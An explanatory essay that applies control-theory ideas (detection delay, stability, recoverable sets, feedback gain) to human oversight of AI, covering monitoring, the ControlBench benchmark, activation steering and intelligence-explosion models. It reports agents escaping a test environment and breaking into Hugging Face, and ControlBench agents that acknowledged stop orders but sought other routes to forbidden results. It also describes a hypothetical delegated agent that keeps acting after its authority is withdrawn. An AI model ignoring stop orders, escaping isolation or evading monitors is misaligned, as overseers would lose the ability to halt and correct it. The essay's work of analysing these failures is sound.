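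Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tried to measure a similar improvement by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

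That is a large margin, but recorded agents can't react, so a replay tests only the sensor. It can't show whether staff would have believed the alert or whether their order would have stopped the agents. OpenAI also built the system after the incident, knowing what had happened.

A live case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

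### Intervening before the deadline

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on what the system is doing. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, defines human control of an operation as being able to prevent, interrupt or contain serious unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires". This test applies whether or not the machine meant to defy anyone.

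The time to be counted runs from the start of the problem until somebody has confirmed that the intervention worked:

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver + time to confirm < time until unacceptable harm

This is more useful than a general promise of human oversight, because an organisation can measure most of the left-hand side in drills. The article also warns against relying on averages. If nine responses take 10 minutes each and one takes 20 hours, the average is just over two hours. That average looks safe if harm would follow after three hours, even though one response was 17 hours late.

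The article seems generous in classing the UK test runs as unauthorised activity followed by containment, one of its milder categories. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code within a day, the institute would have intervened about ten hours too late. The harm was avoided for a reason unrelated to the speed of the feedback loop, so its avoidance should not count in the loop's favour in a test based on available time.

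The test's weak point is its right-hand side, the time it takes for harm to occur. Engineers can calculate how long a reactor takes to overheat, but how quickly an AI agent can cause harm depends on what it does. According to the article, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. An agent can submit a form in seconds, so a response that takes an hour would come too late to prevent it.

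For actions that happen faster than people can respond, the article recommends limits that people set in advance and the AI can't change. OpenAI has come to a similar conclusion about training, and now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Such limits can work before anyone detects a problem, but only if the AI can't get around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

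When nobody knows whether the system is within its limits, the article calls control "unverified" and says that the organisation should reduce the AI's permissions until it has better evidence. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff are likewise expected to pause the activity if they can't tell whether an alarm is genuine. This means that false alarms interrupt useful work. OpenAI told Congress that it eventually wants its monitors to shut down activity automatically when a problem is serious enough. That would remove most of the time spent deciding, but it would also remove the human check that might have caught a false alarm.

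### When the system doesn't yield

A correction can be right and arrive on time but still have no effect. Suppose the controller in the delay example has no delay and uses k = 0.5, but the plant responds to only one correction in three. On average, this is like using a k of about 0.17, which is below the minimum of 0.2, so the error grows.

The opinion piece in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which the operator of a military logistics system withdraws the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a second software agent, to which the system had delegated some work, keeps issuing changes through another service. The operator sees a confirmation and believes the problem is over.

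Security specialists raised a similar worry at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had more than 400 participants. Some participants pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it may have access to many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop's report recommends more work on ways to withdraw an agent's credentials and contain everything it is authorised to reach.

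Runtime authority over a system can come from training the model to follow stop orders, or from something outside the model that enforces them whether or not the model cooperates. OpenAI's 35-second stop is enforced from outside. It prevents further output but can't undo anything the model has already done.

### What ControlBench measures

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety research has paid too little attention to runtime authority. A model may behave well on the whole and still carry on when someone tells it to stop. They call the property that such a model lacks "controllability", which is different from Kalman's controllability in control theory.

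ControlBench is a set of 900 tasks for AI agents that involve computer security. Every task has a goal, a restriction or order that the agent should respect, a result that the agent must therefore not pursue, and a rule for judging the outcome. An agent fails if it keeps working toward the forbidden result. The agents in the main experiments ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without one of two sets of publicly available safeguards.

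| Setting | Overall failure rate | Approximate number of failures in 900 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 567 |
| SafeSkills | 0.58 | 522 |
| AutoSkills | 0.59 | 531 |

The safeguards prevented only about 40 failures in 900 tasks. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could account for part of that improvement. The results also come from a single agent framework and a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

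Why the agents failed is less clear. Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks with techniques for getting models to do things they should refuse, then had a language model filter the tasks and people revise them. Most models are already trained to refuse such requests, so an agent may pass a task because it refuses the harmful goal rather than because it obeys the order. An agent that fails may be bad at obeying restrictions or willing to do harm.

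Researchers could separate the two by giving agents the same tasks without the order. If agents pursued the forbidden result in 95% of tasks without the order and 63% with it, the order would have prevented about a third of these cases. If the rate was 63% either way, the order would have had no effect. The three settings in the table differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them can't show whether the order had an effect.

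Harmless tasks would be an even cleaner test. For example, an agent might be renaming a thousand files when its user tells it to stop after the first hundred. If it carries on, the cause can't be a willingness to do harm. Such tasks would also show whether an agent works normally when nobody has told it to stop, which Li and colleagues include in their definition of controllability. ControlBench can't show this, because an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

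The benchmark's use of dangerous tasks is defensible because a stop order matters most in those tasks, and an agent that yields only when little is at stake would offer little reassurance. Li and colleagues also describe how many agents acknowledged a restriction and added cautious language, but then looked for another route to the forbidden result or completed useful parts of it. These agents seem to have treated the order as a preference to take into account. This behaviour is better evidence of a failure to yield than the overall rates are, but Li and colleagues don't report what share of the failures followed this pattern.

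Li and colleagues argue that being aligned and yielding to authority are different properties, and that better alignment won't automatically produce the second. They are probably right, since a well-meaning agent may be convinced that its overseers are mistaken. But the ambiguity matters for their argument, because a test that mixes the two properties can't show that an agent can have one without the other.

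The ControlBench paper proposes a separate layer of software that would check an agent's actions before they take effect. The layer would also keep a restriction in force for the whole task, so that the agent couldn't treat it as something said earlier in a conversation. Control would then depend on a mechanism outside the model rather than on the model's willingness to obey. The paper describes this layer as a design target. It has not been built, so whether it would lower the failure rate on ControlBench is still unknown.

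## Stability: what would it mean to recover control?

Overseers who correct an AI system in time still need the correction to last. Control theory treats this as a question of stability, which means that a system stays near a given state or set of states, or returns there after a disturbance. Whether a system is stable therefore depends on which state or states are meant. The cart with the faulty position sensor was stable, but it came to rest 3 units from its target.

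Organisations can be stable in a bad state too. A team that rarely checks an AI system's work finds few mistakes, so it sees no reason to check more. If a manager orders one week of thorough checks, the team may soon go back to checking rarely. Careful checking also sustains itself, because the team keeps finding mistakes and so has a reason to continue.

Stability can preserve harmful behavior as well as good behavior. A model is stable if it stays honest when users press it to lie, but also if it returns to a harmful goal after its developer has tried to train the goal away. Nosrati and colleagues hope that stability analysis can keep a language model's outputs bounded and reliable. Boundedness alone does little to ensure safety, since an answer limited to a thousand words is bounded even if its content is harmful.

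Anyone who talks about recovering control first has to specify a safe set, such as the states in which a stop order works and no unauthorised copy of the model is running. They can then ask whether the system returns to that set, and from how far away.

### Steering a model from layer to layer

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the most common industrial controller to a language model's internal activity. This is the clearest transfer of stability theory to language models so far, but it addresses a much smaller problem than recovering control.

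Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. To reduce toxic language, for example, researchers run the model on toxic and non-toxic text and record the average activity at each layer for each kind of text. They subtract the toxic average from the non-toxic one to get a direction, and adding that direction to the model's activity pushes it toward non-toxic language.

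Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers as steps in time. The error at layer k, written r(k), is the average activity for the desired text minus the average for the undesired text. Their correction is

u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd [r(k) − r(k−1)]

PID control combines three terms. The proportional term, with gain Kp, responds to the present error. The integral term responds to the sum of past errors and would remove the cart's lasting error on a slope. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking quickly.

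Earlier steering methods add or remove a multiple of the difference at the current layer, which makes them proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues prove that such methods leave a lasting error if something keeps disturbing the activity. For small differences, the error follows a rule of the form

r(k+1) = a[r(k) − u(k)] + w

In a real model, a is a matrix that describes how a layer passes on small differences, and w is a disturbance caused by differences between prompts. The effect can be shown with single numbers. If a is 0.9, w is 1 and the error starts at 4, then with Kp = 0.5 and no other term, the error falls to about 1.8 and stays there. A higher gain reduces the remaining error, but the loop becomes unstable before the error gets down to 0.5.

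An integral term with Ki = 0.2 removes the lasting error, because the sum of past errors grows until the correction cancels the disturbance. It also makes the error overshoot, passing zero at the fourth step and reaching about −0.9 before it decays to zero.

For real models, the proof requires limits on how strongly the layers amplify differences and on the size of the gains. Under those limits, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that some derivative gain keeps the loop stable, and that the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger. They saw the same pattern in a 150-layer model with random weights and in the trained model Qwen2.5-3B. With proportional steering, the error levelled off away from zero. Adding the integral term removed that error but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

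### How much toxicity it removed

In the main test, two small models continued 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to study toxic language. A classifier and another language model, the judge, then labeled the continuations as toxic or non-toxic. Mean-AcT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, is proportional steering that accounts for corrections at previous layers.

| Model and measure | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID |
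|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, toxic according to classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma2-2B, toxic according to judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Llama3-8B, toxic according to classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B, toxic according to judge | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

PID did best in every row, but proportional steering had already achieved most of the reduction in toxicity. For Gemma2-2B, the gap between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction under both the classifier and the judge, but their figures support this only for the classifier. Measured by the judge, toxicity fell by a factor of 4.6 for Gemma2-2B and 3.4 for Llama3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama3-8B.

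The theorems describe where the error settles in the long run, but a model of this size has only a few dozen layers, so it may finish an answer before the error settles. The method is also less of a feedback loop than its name suggests, because the loop is closed only while researchers design the corrections. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the corrections in advance from averages over training texts, and in the toxicity test they add the same corrections whatever the prompt.

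The most important limitation for safety is that PID steering requires someone to already know the target. Toxic and non-toxic sentences are easy to collect, but nobody has a reliable collection of activity from models that are scheming and models that aren't. The proof that PID steering can bring a model's average activity closer to a chosen target applies whether or not the target is a good one.

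### The recoverable set

Being stable after a small push doesn't guarantee recovery from a large one. The eigenvalue test from the first section assumes that a controller can push as hard as it likes, and real controllers can't. Suppose that a deviation x grows by 20% at every step, and that the correction u must lie between −1 and 1:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

From x = 4, the deviation would grow to 4.8 without correction, but the strongest correction brings it down to 3.8. The next two steps bring it to 3.56 and 3.27, and it reaches zero at step 9. From x = 6, growth adds 1.2 and the strongest correction removes only 1, so x rises to 6.2, then 6.44, and passes 10 by step 9.

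The boundary lies where the strongest correction exactly cancels the growth:

1.2x − 1 = x, so x = 5

When the deviation is exactly 5, the controller can hold it steady but can't reduce it. The same is true at −5, so the recoverable set, the states from which the available inputs can bring the system back, contains every deviation strictly between −5 and 5. In general, the boundary is the largest possible correction divided by the growth rate per step, here 1/0.2 = 5.

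| Starting deviation | Steps to reach zero at full effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 4.9 | 22 |
| 4.99 | 35 |
| 5 or more | Never |

Regaining control is "impossible", in the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, from every state outside the recoverable set, and "extremely costly" from states just inside its edge. The number of steps is also a natural measure of what Apollo's taxonomy calls persistence.

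The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" in the Singapore Consensus can mean that no path exists, as at x = 6 in the example. It can also mean that a path exists but the operator can't tell, which may happen at x = 4 if the operator doesn't know the growth rate or the limit on corrections. A government would want to respond differently to the two cases, since more information could solve only the second.

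The boundary isn't visible from the state alone. A deviation of 4.9 becomes 4.88 after one step at full effort, and one of 5.1 becomes 5.12. An operator with a slightly noisy sensor couldn't tell which system was recovering. Crossing the boundary also wouldn't cause immediate harm, so recovery could become impossible long before the damage occurs.

### What someone would have to measure

For AI, the example is most nearly literal when a rogue program is copying itself from computer to computer. If the number of infected computers grows by 20% a day and responders can clean 1,000 a day, they can eliminate the program as long as fewer than 5,000 computers are infected when they start.

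Even here, the answer depends on numbers that responders would have to estimate in a hurry. At 10% growth the boundary is 10,000 machines, and at 25% it is 4,000. If 4,000 machines are infected, a small error in the estimated growth rate could change whether the situation looks recoverable. Delay also lowers the boundary. If responders need three days to get started, they can recover only if fewer than about 2,900 machines are infected at the outset.

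An intelligent program might also change the numbers by spreading faster once the cleaning started or by attacking responders' tools. As with the cart's adversary, the calculation would then hold only if the program's changes stayed within a stated limit.

Most losses of control that worry policymakers don't have an agreed x. If an agency's staff have stopped checking an AI system's decisions, someone would first have to define the deviation and the safe set, then measure how fast unchecked reliance grows and how much of it the agency could reverse in a month. Staff who have forgotten how to do the work might take years to retrain. Until someone has measured these things, saying that the agency is "outside the recoverable set" means no more than that it is probably too late to recover control.

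### When growth feeds itself

In the example, the deviation grows because each step builds on the last. Many researchers expect something similar in AI research, with better AI systems speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the strongest version, in which systems that automate all of AI research quickly develop better systems, which then do the same.

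Whether such a loop runs away depends on its gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Greater efficiency makes the next improvement easier or, more often, harder to find, and it also produces more capable AI systems that can help look for it.

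An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the paths. Progress accelerates without any extra researchers or computing power if

(direct effect of efficiency on the pace of improvement) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on the pace) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate rises only if the pace of improvement increases by a larger percentage than efficiency does. Suppose efficiency doubles. If the total elasticity is 1.2, the pace is multiplied by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by about 15%. If the elasticity is 0.8, the pace is multiplied by only 1.74, so the growth rate falls by about 13%.

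This resembles the eigenvalue test, and the version of the model that includes the wider economy uses an eigenvalue, but the two thresholds separate different outcomes. A disturbance to the cart dies out when the cart's eigenvalues are below 1 in size, whereas AI keeps improving when the total elasticity is below 1, but at a falling percentage rate. A research loop that is "stable" in this sense would not return AI to any earlier level of ability.

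### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of 1. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. Under these figures, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

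To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough.

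The conclusion is fragile because the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be about 19% per point, well over the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the return to research. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of the threefold one lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But if research effort is growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

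In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks a different question and gets a figure much closer to the threshold. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power, and argues that both must improve fast enough. If only the amount per unit improves, the tasks that still need people slow the research down, and if only the share grows, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

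Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. An efficiency value of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 times would be just enough to keep progress from slowing. But the 95% range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

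The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the loop could be too weak now and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength over the past two years, while Tadepalli's condition describes where it is heading as automation continues.

Other researchers disagree about what might stop it. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty observe that AI agents have so far made the easiest improvements, which may soon run out. Improvements in one part of the work may also stop mattering. If two steps of training each take half the computation, cutting one step's computation by a factor of 100 doesn't quite halve the total.

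A shortage of computing power for experiments could also limit the acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI companies and found in its baseline model that research labour could largely replace computing power, so a shortage need not stop the acceleration. A shortage might stop it, however, if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models. Tadepalli's model omits this limit, so it may make an intelligence explosion look easier than it is.

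Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds the time each cycle of AI improvement takes. If each generation of AI takes six months to build its successor, ability can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. That would require ever shorter generations, such as six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, which add up to a year. Real generations can't keep shrinking forever, because training and testing take time. Growth could still be faster than exponential before generations reached their minimum length.

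### Fast growth is not loss of control

None of these models contains a variable for human control. A research loop could accelerate while every system in it still stopped when ordered to. People could also lose control of systems whose abilities had stopped improving, for example if an agency's staff forgot how to work without them.

Fast growth may still make loss of control more likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement "might increase the risks" of losing control. Cunningham and colleagues point out that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The Forethought paper adds that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors, and that with larger jumps between models, society would lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful ones.

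Greater ability can change how fast deviations grow and how strongly people can respond, though it isn't itself a deviation. If more capable systems made problems grow by 50% per step instead of 20%, the boundary of the recoverable set would shrink from 5 to 2. If the same progress also made the strongest correction two and a half times as large, the boundary would stay at 5. The case for alarm therefore depends on safeguards failing to keep pace with the problems they have to contain. That is plausible, because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve ability, but an estimate of the research loop's gain doesn't establish it.

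### Calculations and comparisons

Stability can be calculated when someone has written down the state, the target and the rule by which the state changes. PID steering meets this standard for small differences in average activity. The growth models also meet it, but their inputs are so uncertain that the answer can fall on either side of the threshold. The recoverable set can be calculated exactly for the equation above, and could be estimated roughly for something countable, such as infected computers.

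Part of this problem can be calculated for machinery run by language models. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) reviews systems such as robots and power grids in which a language model chooses goals or settings and a conventional controller makes the fast adjustments. Du and Chan note that language models have no stability properties of their own, so any guarantee of stability has to come from the conventional controller. If that controller tolerates disturbances and the model's mistakes are small enough, the machinery stays close to its intended state.

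Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each design needs its own limit on the model's mistakes. They assume only that large mistakes are unlikely. If a model changes the settings every minute, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous mistake each time, it will make one about once a week on average. Designers therefore put a filter between the model and the controller to block unsafe settings. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's main open problem.

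People who speak of a model's "stable values", or of restoring society to a "stable" relationship with AI, are drawing an analogy with stability in control theory. The analogy can prompt useful questions about which state they want to return to and how much effort the return would take. But as with a model's goals, nobody has defined that state precisely enough to calculate a boundary.
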